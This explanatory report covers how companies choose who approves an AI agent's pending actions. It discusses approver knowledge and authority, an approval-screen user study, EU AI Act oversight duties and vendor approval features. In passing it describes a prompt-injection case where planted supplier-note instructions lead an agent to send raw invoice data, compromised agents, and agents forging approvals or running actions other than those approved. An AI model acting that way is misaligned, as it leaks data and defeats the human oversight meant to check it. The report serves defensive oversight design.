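# Choosing who approves an AI agent's pending action in enterprise workflows

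## What does it mean to approve an agent's pending action?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. There is no agreed definition, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, adopts roughly this one. An agent with access to an ordering system can cancel an order, for example, while a plain chatbot can only describe how to do it. An enterprise agent works inside a company's own systems, such as its customer database, accounts, and email. Employees give it a goal in ordinary language and it works out the steps.

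Some of those steps are hard or impossible to undo, so companies make their agents stop before certain actions until a person says yes or no. The operation that waits is the *pending action*. The employee who gave the agent its task is the *requester*, and the person who allows or blocks the action is the *approver*. The requester can also be the approver, which is often the simplest arrangement. But a company can also send the decision to the requester's manager, to whoever is responsible for the affected data or system, or to a shared list that a group works through.

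### How an agent pauses

The pause is possible because the language model inside an agent never carries out actions itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation, such as cancelling an order, and supplies details, such as the order number. Other software runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then generates its next step. Before the operation runs, a program can hold the call for as long as a person needs.

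OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers, describes how approval works. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under some condition; in one example, an email needs approval only if its subject line mentions a refund. When the model requests such a call, the software first checks for an existing decision. If it finds none, it stops the run and shows the agent's name, the tool's name and the details of the call. It can save the run's full state to a database, so the decision can come much later. The run then resumes where it stopped, and the software either executes the call or drops it.

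In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers on its hosting platform, an approval request can stay open for months while the agent does not run. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead describes a design that stores a snapshot of the pending call and lets the agent work on other tasks. The call later runs from the snapshot, so its details cannot change between the request and the approval. The organisation also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) offers a choice between ending the action and holding it. Cloudflare's sample code for an expense claim schedules a reminder after four hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24.

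None of these mechanisms determines who answers the request. OpenAI's sample program asks whoever is sitting at the terminal. In Cloudflare's sample interface, the approve button records every decision under the name "admin". These are only teaching examples, but they show that a developer can build a good pause without considering the *approval route*, the rule that determines which person or group receives the request.

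### One action or a standing permission

People use "approved" for decisions that vary widely in scope. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a permission as a unit of policy that allows a specific operation or kind of access. It defines an approval as an explicit confirmation from a user or designated reviewer that either permits one sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do.

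*HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposal for keeping a company's rules intact when it switches agent providers, illustrates the difference with a purchasing example. Being technically able to create purchase orders does not give an agent the authority to do so. The spending limit of the employee it works for is a standing permission, so orders within that limit can go ahead without review. A manager's approval of a larger order covers only that order, with its supplier, amount and delivery address. If the agent then changes the address, the manager has to decide again.

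Software does not always separate approving one action from granting a standing permission. In OpenAI's toolkit, an approval normally covers a single call, but the approver can add a setting that automatically approves later calls. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can ask for approval of a whole category of commands for the rest of a session, as Majid notes. An approver who accepts either option grants a standing permission, and someone with good grounds for approving one call may not be the right person to grant it.

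An approval can also become outdated, as Zhou and Zhang point out. For example, a customer's contact details may change while a message to that customer waits for approval. Majid proposes checking authority a second time, immediately before the agent acts.

### Whose access rights the agent uses

Business systems allow or block a request based on the account behind it, so an agent needs an account to work under. There are three main possibilities.

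An agent can act on behalf of the signed-in user who made the request, using only the rights that user already has. Microsoft calls agents of this kind assistive. An autonomous agent has its own identity, and an administrator gives rights directly to that identity. It can work in the background with no user present.

Third, the agent may run on the credentials of the person who built it. In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product employees use to build agents for one another, both the builder's credentials and the end user's are available by default. Microsoft warns that with the builder's credentials, an end user might retrieve information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits. An administrator can switch off the builder's credentials option, but agents that run on a schedule then fail because nobody is there to sign in. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*,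 agents that employees reach through the workplace chat service Slack also generally rely on a shared or builder-configured connection, because Slack cannot pause the run for a user to log in.

The account an agent runs on affects what an approval can allow. If the agent runs on the requester's account, the requester can approve only actions they could have taken by hand, though the work might have taken them several weeks instead of a minute. If it runs on the builder's account or its own, the requester may be able to approve actions that they lack permission to take themselves.

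Microsoft distinguishes an agent's owner, who manages it technically, from its sponsor, who is accountable for its business purpose and decides whether it stays in use. This report calls them the *agent owner* and *agent sponsor*. Neither is necessarily responsible for the records the agent changes. That responsibility belongs to the *resource owner*, the person or team responsible for the affected data or system.

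### Why only some actions need an approver

A company needs to choose an approver only for the actions it holds for a person's approval, which are a minority. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual filter, in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions unconditionally, a second lets low-risk actions through, and a person reviews the rest. The rules sort actions by whether anyone can reverse them and how much damage a mistake would do. Without such a filter, people get so many prompts that they start to click "approve" by reflex.

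The actions that still need approval tend to be similar across companies. Cloudflare lists financial approvals, bulk data operations and changes to access rights among the common cases. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* adds rarer and more drastic ones, such as permanently blocking a bank account or restarting a safety-critical industrial process.

The remainder may be small. Anthropic sampled about a million tool calls made through its public API and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, though involvement can mean much less than approving the action. These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is comparatively easy. A company would also want to hold some reversible actions, because a mistake may take a week to reverse.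 So 0.8% is a poor estimate of the share that needs approval in, say, a sales department. It does suggest that most of an agent's actions will never reach an approver, which makes it practical for a company to consider who should approve each kind of held action.

Not every held action has to go to a person. In an internal sample from March 2026, OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approved 99.1% of the agent's requests to go beyond its confined workspace.

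For the actions that do reach a person, the four candidates are:

- the requester, who is usually at hand and whose yes would be a *self-approval*;
- the requester's manager;
- the resource owner;
- an *approval queue*, a shared list of requests that any member of a group may decide.

Possible approvers differ in what they know about the action and in their right to permit it, and they can have one without the other.

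### The case of the 1,200 customer records

A sales employee asks an agent to clean up duplicate records in the company's customer database. The agent searches the database, groups the records that seem to describe the same customer, and picks one record in each group to keep. These steps don't change the database, so they need no approval. The agent then pauses before its pending action, which would merge and delete 1,200 records, some of which billing and other teams also use.

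The number of requests an approver sees depends on how the developer built the agent. According to Salesforce's *Merging Records*, code can merge one main record with at most two others at a time in the company's customer database. A job of this size therefore requires at least 400 merges, which the developer could present to the approver as hundreds of separate requests or as one. Here we assume a single request.

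A mistaken merge would be hard to repair. HubSpot's *Merge records* warns that records in HubSpot, another widely used customer database, cannot be unmerged. By default the merged record also gets a new identification number, which can break other software that looks customers up by the old one, and both original records drop out of any automated workflows they were in. In Salesforce, the main record's fields take precedence even when they are empty. If the agent picks the wrong main record, the merged record will lack a payment contact that appeared only on the duplicate, unless someone copied it across first.

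The employee knows what the request was supposed to achieve and knows some of these customers personally. The agent might treat two entries for one hospital as duplicates, while the employee remembers that a clinic on the same site buys and pays separately. But the employee's own customers may be a small part of the 1,200, and knowing them doesn't tell the employee what billing does with the records. The employee is entitled to withdraw or narrow the request, but it is less clear whether the employee may also permit the merge. Oracle's *Submitting Merge Operations* describes business software in which a salesperson can by default view duplicates but not merge them, whereas sales managers and administrators can do both. If the agent ran on its builder's account, it might bypass that restriction without anyone having decided that it should.

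The manager would know more about the department, including which colleagues look after the other customers, whether the clean-up is worth the disruption this month, and perhaps that two salespeople are disputing a customer whose records the agent proposes to combine. But the manager probably did not see the original instruction or how the agent matched the records. In Oracle's default set-up, the manager's account could carry out the merge, and the manager has the standing to direct the employee's work. However, a merge there also updates the change history and last-modified date of every transaction linked to the duplicates, and authority over a sales team does not obviously include authority over finance's transactions.

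The owner of the database is in a better position to know which other systems read these records and what would happen to them. Certinia's *Merging Accounts*, for accounting software that works with Salesforce, describes a requirement that a salesperson could easily miss. Merging customer accounts requires a validation step beforehand and a balance update afterwards. The standard merge checks none of the accounting data, and skipping the other two steps may leave that data invalid. A database owner who knows this can refuse the batch or allow it only with those steps included, and the decision is properly the owner's as far as the database goes. But the owner may not know whether two similarly named firms are really one customer. If finance is responsible for the billing information in those records, this pending action has two resource owners.

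When a request goes to an IT queue, whichever member of the group opens it answers it. That person can check whether the agent's account has suitable rights and whether a recent backup exists, and may foresee technical problems. For example, Oracle warns that complex merges can time out and advises trying them in a test environment first. But the person is unlikely to recognise the customers or know why the employee wanted the clean-up. Administrators often have the technical access to run a merge like this one, but their authority to decide that the business should lose 1,200 records depends on what sales and finance have agreed to leave to IT.

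## What must an approver know and have the right to decide?

Each candidate approver in the customer-records case knows something the others don't, and each has some claim to authority over the merge. An approver needs to know what the requester wanted, what the action will do, what depends on the affected resource, and which policy applies. The approver also needs authority, which means the right to commit the resource and accept the risk, and the practical freedom to refuse.

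### The knowledge to judge an action

An approver who doesn't know what the requester wanted can judge only whether an action looks reasonable in general. A merge of 1,200 customer records might pass every technical check and still be a mistake because the employee meant only customers who had stopped buying. The approver also needs to know what the requester ruled out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads planted instructions in a supplier's note, copies raw invoice rows into a file, and asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the user has approved the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, report.csv. An approver who knows neither the restriction nor where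 the file came from has no reason to refuse.

The example also shows why it can be hard to know what an action will do. "Send report.csv to the auditor" describes the action exactly but leaves out the one fact that matters. Hossain and colleagues call a violation *local* if it is visible in the proposed call, as with a transfer to a prohibited recipient, and *cumulative* if someone has to relate the call to earlier steps to see it. Similarly, a list of 1,200 record numbers completely identifies the merge, but nobody can tell from it which payment contacts will disappear.

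Often neither the instruction nor the agent's history shows what depends on the resource. In the merge case, billing software may rely on the old identification numbers, but the agent may never have opened that software and the employee may never have heard of it. The people who run the connected systems usually know about these dependencies, and others can learn about them from documentation if someone keeps it current.

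An approver must also know company policy, which may forbid an action that the requester wants and that would do no damage. For example, a company might require staff to keep the records of closed accounts for some years, or bar bulk deletions in the last week of a quarter. Sometimes a team has no policy, and its approvers have only their own habits to apply. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that the freedom people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. It recommends that teams agree on which actions may proceed, which need approval, and who checks the effects.

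### The authority to permit it

The right to commit a resource is the right to decide that the company will spend this money, delete these records or disclose this information. Someone can have an account that is able to do these things without having the right to decide on them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes permissions, which name interfaces, from authority, which describes consequences. For example, permission to send email does not settle which emails the holder should send. The paper also describes how a restriction disappears as it passes between systems. An instruction to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, and the mail service then checks only that the credential is valid, so every check succeeds without enforcing the original limit.

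The same thing can happen with a human approver, such as an IT administrator whose account can run the merge. Spending limits have a further weakness because permissions for single actions don't limit the whole task. Wei and Xiong note that two agents with permission for one purchase each will make two purchases. Likewise, an approver with a limit of €5,000 per order could approve three €4,000 orders from one job and commit €12,000.

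Accepting the risk is a separate decision from committing the resource, although one person often makes both. Suppose an agent proposes to buy a €3,000 software subscription and upload the customer list to it. The marketing manager controls the budget and can commit the money, but many companies would let only a privacy or security officer accept the risk that the supplier leaks the list. In the merge case, the database owner may have the right to permit deletions, while only finance can accept the risk that some invoices will go to the wrong address.

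Finally, an approver has to be able to say no in practice. Otherwise the approval is a formality, even if the approver understands the action perfectly. A junior analyst may hesitate to reject a request from the head of the department. Someone with 60 requests waiting and a response-time target has a strong reason to approve them, and so does someone who receives a request an hour before a deadline. Software can also make refusal harder. If the only way to reject one doubtful merge is to cancel the whole clean-up, some approvers will allow the merge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, recommends that tools let people choose between denying a single action and ruling out the whole approach. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

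In ordinary work, the person who knows whether an action is right can easily be someone who isn't allowed to approve it. Suppose an agent proposes to change the bank account into which an employee's salary is paid. A payroll clerk may know that the change is genuine because the employee came to the desk an hour ago to ask for it. But if only the payroll manager may approve such changes, the clerk can't permit it. The manager can, but sees only a name and an account number. Economists have modelled this old problem in organisations, where superiors have the right to decide but know less than their subordinates. The company can either pass the clerk's information to the manager or change the rules so that the clerk can approve the change.

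### How much the approval screen can supply

A company has more freedom in choosing an approver if software can supply the knowledge that the approver lacks. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Hossain and colleagues published in November 2026. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, for 960 decisions in all. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some ran to 12 steps. Half of the proposed actions were benign, and the rest violated a restriction that the user had set, some locally and others cumulatively.

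The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, like a conventional approval prompt. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original authorisation and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of approving the action. It quoted the user's restriction, listed the exact transfer, and linked the two with a statement of the combined effect. In the invoice case, that statement began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The volunteer could open the log entries behind the statement. The screen gave no verdict, so the volunteer still had to compare the effect with the restriction.

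The main measure was the *unsafe approval rate*, the share of actions that approvers should have refused but approved. Each screen had 120 unsafe and 120 benign proposals.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Benign actions approved | Correct decisions | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 68.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 73.3% | 23.4 s |
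| Original authorisation and log added | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 77.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts organised by consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 80.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description. Volunteers also understood the requests better with the log, answering 76.7% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57.1% with the short description.

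The evidence that the arrangement of the facts helped is weaker. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the trials, Hossain and colleagues estimated that organising the facts by consequence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. Their 95% credible interval, which their model gives a 95% probability of containing the true difference, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The data favour the consequence screen but are compatible with no benefit. The evidence for a time saving, of about five seconds per decision, is a little stronger, though that interval also comes close to zero. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each screen had seven unsafe approvals out of 30. A single sentence about the consequence may leave out too much when the data has passed through several files.

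Better information had drawbacks. The median decision took about twice as long with the consequence screen as with the short description. At those speeds, someone who decides 60 requests a day would spend 33 minutes on them instead of 16. Volunteers rated both fuller screens as considerably more demanding. They also approved slightly fewer benign actions as the screens became fuller, although with 20 people per screen this decline could be due to chance.

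Even a small decline could matter in a company, where unsafe requests would be much rarer than in the experiment. If ten of 1,000 requests were unsafe and approvers made errors at the same rates as in the experiment, those who saw the short description would approve five or six unsafe actions and reject about 80 legitimate ones. With the consequence screen, they would approve two or three unsafe actions and reject about 140 legitimate ones. The extra rejections are worthwhile for actions that could leak customer data, but not for actions that are merely inconvenient to undo. The error rates would probably be different in a company, though. Hossain and colleagues expect people who rarely see a violation to get used to approving, which was unlikely to happen to volunteers who saw several violations in 20 minutes.

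The experiment has other limits. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, and they describe the results as exploratory. The volunteers were not professional reviewers, and they worked through a fixed set of invented cases, so wrong answers had no consequences for anyone.

They also saw consequence statements that were always correct. In a working system, those statements would come from software that records the agent's calls and tracks which data went into which file. In a separate test, the researchers' version of this software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. When its records of the agent's activity were incomplete, it caught 63.8% of cumulative violations, down from 86.2%. An approver who trusts the statements will probably approve most of the violations the software misses.

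When the researchers in that test stopped the software from comparing actions with the user's own restriction, it caught only 37.5% of cumulative violations, and its false alarms rose from five to 15 in 120 benign cases. An approver therefore has to know what the requester allowed, and a general warning that an action is sensitive is a weak substitute.

### What this implies for the choice of approver

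The four screens covered only part of what an approver needs to know. The exact details of the call describe what the action will do, the authorisation shows what the user wanted, and the log shows how the agent arrived at its proposal. None of the screens was designed to tell volunteers which other systems depended on a file or record, and the relevant policy was a restriction set by the user, not a company rule.

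A screen could also show some of this, such as the fact that billing software reads these records, or the company's rule on bulk deletions. But someone has to write that information down first, and for dependencies this will usually be the resource owner. That effort is easier to justify for a kind of action that recurs every week than for one that comes up once a year. Some knowledge is also hard to write down in advance. The sales employee may not think of the hospital and its clinic as a special case until the two names appear side by side. In such cases, the company may need to ask the employee directly, even if someone else makes the decision.

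A screen could explain the billing consequences to the sales employee, but the employee would still have no right to approve changes to finance's data. Finance can delegate that right, for example by letting sales approve merges of fewer than 50 records with no unpaid invoices. It has to do so before the request arrives, and the agent's developer can't do it on finance's behalf by adding an approve button. This suggests that a company designing an approval route should first work out who has the authority, and then what those people need to see. If it starts with whoever knows most or is available, the request may go to someone who has no right to approve it.

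Approvers may not be able to use the information they are shown. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants could reread the full requirements at any time, inspect the code and run their own tests, so they had everything they needed to find the defect. Self-rated beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1%. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results are consistent with the idea that subject knowledge helps people use the evidence they have.

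Participants' prior use of AI agents made no detectable difference to their success. Confidence wasn't a useful sign either. In 79% of the cases where someone missed a defect and rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five. A company looking for a knowledgeable approver should therefore give more weight to what people know about the affected work than to how often they use agents or how sure they sound.

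Expertise seems to help less when someone has tampered with the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic office tasks with agents the researchers had compromised. Among participants who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% reported anything unusual. The rate was 6.8% among people with advanced IT or coding expertise and 9.6% among the rest. These rates show no advantage for experts, though the gap is too small to show that expertise does harm. Li and colleagues think the professionals judged the quality of the agent's output and took for granted how it was produced. If so, an expert approver would still need the kind of log that Hossain and colleagues tested.

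None of these studies compared kinds of approver. Hossain and colleagues varied the information given to volunteers, who all had the same power to approve or deny. Dissanayake and colleagues compared people with the same role but different levels of expertise, as did Li and colleagues. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared ways of giving permission, with all participants supervising the same simulated day. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put the same pending actions before requesters, their managers, resource owners and members of an approval queue and compared their decisions. Any claim that one of these four is the most accurate approver is therefore an inference from what they are likely to know.

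### What EU law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act also requires both knowledge and authority, though only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses such a system (a *deployer*) must assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support.

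Another provision concerns the system itself. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must provide a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
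- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities have to be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. The first three concern knowledge, mostly of the AI system rather than the business it affects, so an overseer could have all three and still not know what billing does with a customer record. The power to override or stop the system corresponds closely to the freedom to refuse, at least technically. Neither article defines "authority", so neither settles whether it includes the right to commit a particular resource or accept a particular risk.

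The law also leaves open which of the four candidates should decide. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement oversight measures. Neither article requires a person to approve every action, and neither contains a general rule that the overseer must be someone other than the requester. A special rule applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

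Many enterprise agents will fall outside these requirements. A system can be high-risk if its use appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, or if it is part of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. An agent that merges duplicate customer records would ordinarily fall under neither annex. One that filters job applications would probably be high-risk, and the company would then have to show that whoever oversees it is competent, trained and authorised.

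As of December 2026, that duty has not started to apply. After delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July so that the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I. They generally cover a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

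Companies that use AI systems of any risk level already have a milder duty to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate those systems. This would include employees who approve an agent's actions. Before the July amendment, companies had to ensure that these staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The amendment relaxed that requirement on the grounds that it did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones most.

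## How do agent platforms decide whom to ask?

Even when a company knows who has the authority to approve an action, it needs software that can send the request to that person. The simplest approval features can't do this because they ask whoever is chatting with the agent. Other products let the company choose an approver in advance, and some have the parts needed to look one up in the company's records.

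A complete approval route has five steps. For the merge of 1,200 customer records, they would be:

1. A rule catches the agent's call to the merge tool before it runs.
2. The software works out who should decide, for example the database owner.
3. It notifies that person and checks that the answer really comes from them.
4. It ties the answer to this merge and these records.
5. It runs the merge or returns a refusal to the agent.

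### Catching the action

Platforms normally set approval rules for each tool, regardless of the task. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a typical arrangement, still in beta, for agents on its software development platform. An administrator chooses whether each tool runs without approval, requires approval, or is hidden from the agent. By default, tools that only read information run without approval, while tools that write or delete require it. A project can tighten the rules of the group it belongs to but can't loosen them.

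GitLab gives conflicting defaults. It lists "Always Ask" for writing and deleting, but also states that a tool runs without asking if nobody has configured a rule for it. GitLab's development plan gives only the stricter default. An administrator who needs these approvals should set them explicitly.

A rule also has to work wherever the agent runs. In a July 2026 copy of its documentation, GitLab listed as a known issue that the rules had no effect on automated jobs in CI/CD runners, the machines that build and test code. GitLab's site describes the rules as covering automated jobs and doesn't mention the exception, so it is unclear whether the gap remains.

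A default setting can also leave an approval rule unenforced. Creatio is a platform on which companies build business software and agents. Its *Set up tool confirmation* explains that a new approval policy starts in "Observe" mode, which logs the calls the policy covers but lets them run. Creatio recommends this to check that the policy catches the right tools, which is sensible if somebody switches it to "Enforce" afterwards.

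All these rules are fixed settings that the agent can't reinterpret. But in Microsoft's computer-use agents, which operate other programs through the screen, the model's own behaviour triggers the request for review. Microsoft warns that the model may not trigger a request when a person would want one, and that companies shouldn't rely on these requests as a fail-safe.

### Asking whoever is in the conversation

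GitLab shows the user an approval card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. GitLab has no setting to send the card to anyone else, so a user who asked for the work is also the one who approves the agent's actions.

The card resembles the simplest screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, which had the highest rate of unsafe approvals. Workato's *User confirmation* describes a fuller card for agents that work across a company's applications. This card also shows the values the agent has prepared, because models sometimes fill in plausible but wrong ones. A user who asked for a support ticket about one customer is well placed to notice another customer's number on the form.

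Microsoft plans a similar feature for Copilot Studio. Its roadmap entry *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), dated 1 September, describes a switch that lets an agent's builder require approval for a particular tool. A person then sees what the agent intends to do and can approve it, approve it for the session, or deny it. The entry listed the feature as "in development", with general release due that month. Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed the release since, so a company should check before relying on the feature.

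These approval requests appear wherever the agent is deployed, for example in Microsoft Teams. Microsoft writes only that "a person" can approve them, so it is unclear whether anyone in a group chat could answer a request caused by a colleague's task.

Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, also asks the person using the agent to confirm actions. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* tells developers to require confirmation whenever a custom action changes a company's data or does something sensitive, such as sending email on the user's behalf. Developers have to turn confirmation on for each action. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* lists it as an optional property and doesn't give a default.

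In Agentforce, the person using the agent determines what the confirmation can safely allow. If an employee is using it, the action runs with that employee's access rights. If a customer is using it, the action runs with the agent's access rights, and the developer's code has to check which records that customer may see or change.

Asking the user is quick and needs no staff directory, but it fails when no user is present. *Run actions without user confirmation*, from the workplace search and agent product Glean, explains that agents that run on a timer or respond to a new message get stuck at the confirmation step. Glean's remedy is a setting that removes the step. A company that uses this setting to keep an overnight agent running has no approver for that agent's actions, which it could avoid by choosing one in advance.

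### Choosing a person or group in advance

ServiceNow, which many companies use to run their IT support, lets the designer of an automated workflow choose the approver. In ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action*, a workflow can run an agent in autonomous or supervised mode. In supervised mode, the workflow pauses until a "Support User" reviews the agent's work in a chat panel and responds.

The designer must choose a Support User who meets the security criteria set for the agent. If the agent takes on the access rights of different users, the Support User needs the roles required to run it. This is one of the few documented checks on an approver's suitability, but it covers only access to the agent and doesn't check whether the approver has authority over what the agent affects.

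The choice of Support User matters more when the agent has powerful rights of its own. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent runs by default with the rights of the person who started it. An administrator can instead give it a dedicated account with more rights, so people can start work they couldn't do themselves. ServiceNow doesn't explain what happens to the paused workflow if the Support User is away.

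Microsoft's computer-use agents may send approval requests to someone the company didn't intend. The settings include a list of reviewers, but Microsoft notes that only the tool's builder receives requests. If the tool runs on end users' credentials, requests go to the person who set up the connection, provided that person is on the list. The builder knows how the tool works but may know nothing about the work being approved, such as an invoice on the screen.

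Frontegg's *Approval flows* describes a more flexible system, in a product that controls which business applications employees' agents can use. A company builds a chain of steps, assigns one or more groups or individual email addresses to each, and sets the minimum number of people who must approve before the request moves on. For the customer records, the chain could run from sales managers to the database team to finance. The default minimum is one, so any member of a group could decide for that group.

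A rule can require approval without anyone being told about the request. If the company hasn't set up an approval flow, Frontegg puts the request on a page in the product without notifying approvers.

Neither Frontegg nor Creatio explains whether a requester in the approving group or role can approve their own agent's action. A company that needs independent approval should test this before relying on either product, because some systems restrict requesters, as GitHub does for certain code changes.

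Copilot Studio has a separate feature for longer approval chains, described in Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*. The builder of a workflow assigns people to each stage and decides whether the first response is enough or everyone must approve. Conditions between stages can change the route. In Microsoft's example, an AI model screens an expense claim first. If the model approves it and the claim is for $5,000 or less, the claim goes through without a person seeing it. A larger claim goes to a manager, then to a second AI check, and then to finance.

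Assigning the same person to two stages makes the workflow fail, so each stage must have different approvers. A small company whose sales manager also looks after the database would have to redesign the approval chain. The approval also protects only the steps after it in the workflow. If the agent has another tool that can merge records, that tool needs its own approval rule. Microsoft still classes the feature as a preview and advises against using previews in production.

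### Looking up the manager or resource owner

The software can look up the approver when a request arrives instead of storing a fixed name. A stored name becomes wrong when that person changes jobs, and one manager can't be the right approver for every requester. The lookup needs an accurate staff directory to find a manager, and an up-to-date record of who owns what to find a resource owner.

Agent platforms poorly document how they choose approvers. Frontegg suggests sending requests first to the user's direct manager and then to the security team, but the form for creating a step has fields only for groups and email addresses. Frontegg doesn't describe a way to find the manager automatically.

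ServiceNow and Microsoft offer some of the features needed to choose an approver from workflow data. The designer of a ServiceNow workflow can fill in its settings with data from earlier steps, so the Support User could presumably come from a field on the affected record. Microsoft's workflows can also pass values into an approval stage, which accepts an email address or a directory ID as the assignee, so a builder could probably look up the requester's manager and pass on the result. Neither company demonstrates choosing an approver this way or explains what would happen if the directory listed no manager.

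Salesforce can automatically assign an approval to the owner of a record, although this feature wasn't designed for AI agents. Salesforce's *Automate How Agents Accept and Decline Shift Assignments* shows how to set this up for "agents" who are human service staff. A developer could have an AI agent submit a record to a process like this instead of changing the record directly.

The result would depend on what "owner" means in the database. In a sales system, the owner of a customer record is often the salesperson who looks after that customer. A lookup for the 1,200 records could produce dozens of salespeople and nobody from finance or the database team. Microsoft's records of agent owners and sponsors wouldn't solve this, because they concern the agent and not the data.

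None of the documented defaults performs such a lookup or sends the request to the requester's manager or the resource owner.

| Product | Who receives the request at first | What the company can change |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab tool rules (beta) | The user, for tools that write or delete | Whether each tool runs, asks first or stays hidden |
| Microsoft inline approvals (release unconfirmed) | A person in the channel where the agent runs, once the builder turns approval on | Which tools ask first |
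| Microsoft multistage approvals (preview) | Nobody until the builder assigns someone | The people, stages and conditions, and whether one or all must approve |
| Salesforce action confirmation | The user, once the developer turns confirmation on | Which actions ask first |
| ServiceNow supervised mode | The Support User chosen by the workflow's designer | The Support User, the mode and the account the agent runs on |
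| Frontegg approval flows | Nobody until the company sets up a flow | The groups, people, order, minimum number of approvers and time limits |
| Creatio tool confirmation | A designated approver or queue, but only after someone switches the policy to "Enforce" | Whether the user or a designated role approves, and the time limits |

### Checking who answered and what they approved

Choosing the right approver achieves little if someone else can answer for them. Suppose an agent posts "reply yes to merge these records" in a group chat and accepts the first reply. Any member could approve the merge, and so could the agent if it can post under a user's name. The software therefore has to authenticate the approver by checking that the answer comes from that person's account or device.

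The platform also has to make sure that the action the approver accepted is the one that runs. Otherwise a faulty or manipulated agent could show the database owner a merge of 12 records and then merge 1,200. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill combine the two requirements in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026): an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval is tied to exactly the action that runs.

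Products authenticate approvers in different ways. In its version for software suppliers, Frontegg checks the login token for the approver's role. An approval card in a chat usually relies on the user's existing login, which gives little protection if they leave their computer unlocked.

The approver also needs protection from forged requests. Microsoft sends its approval emails from a standard account, and the buttons work only in emails from that account. Each request also names the workflow's creator, to make it harder to pose as the sender.

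After a decision, the company needs an accurate record of who made it. ServiceNow added a setting for this because when a service desk worker started a workflow and a team lead approved it, the audit history could list the worker as the approver. Those entries would have looked like self-approvals to anyone checking the history.

A company's own developers often have to ensure that an agent runs exactly the action a person approved. Amazon Web Services describes agents that pause and send the operation's name and values to the customer's application, which shows the request to a person. In one version, the application can also change the values before the operation runs. The developer then has to make sure that any change happens before the person approves and that nothing alters the values afterwards. An option such as Copilot Studio's "approve for the session" is designed not to require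 an exact match between the approval and the action.

### Sending the request to a separate device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a protocol that lets software ask for a person's approval on a device separate from the one where the task began, usually their phone. It covers both authentication and the details of the action. Auth0, which provides login services to other businesses, supports CIBA, and its *Asynchronous Authorization* explains how AI agents can use it. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, has added CIBA support to its product.

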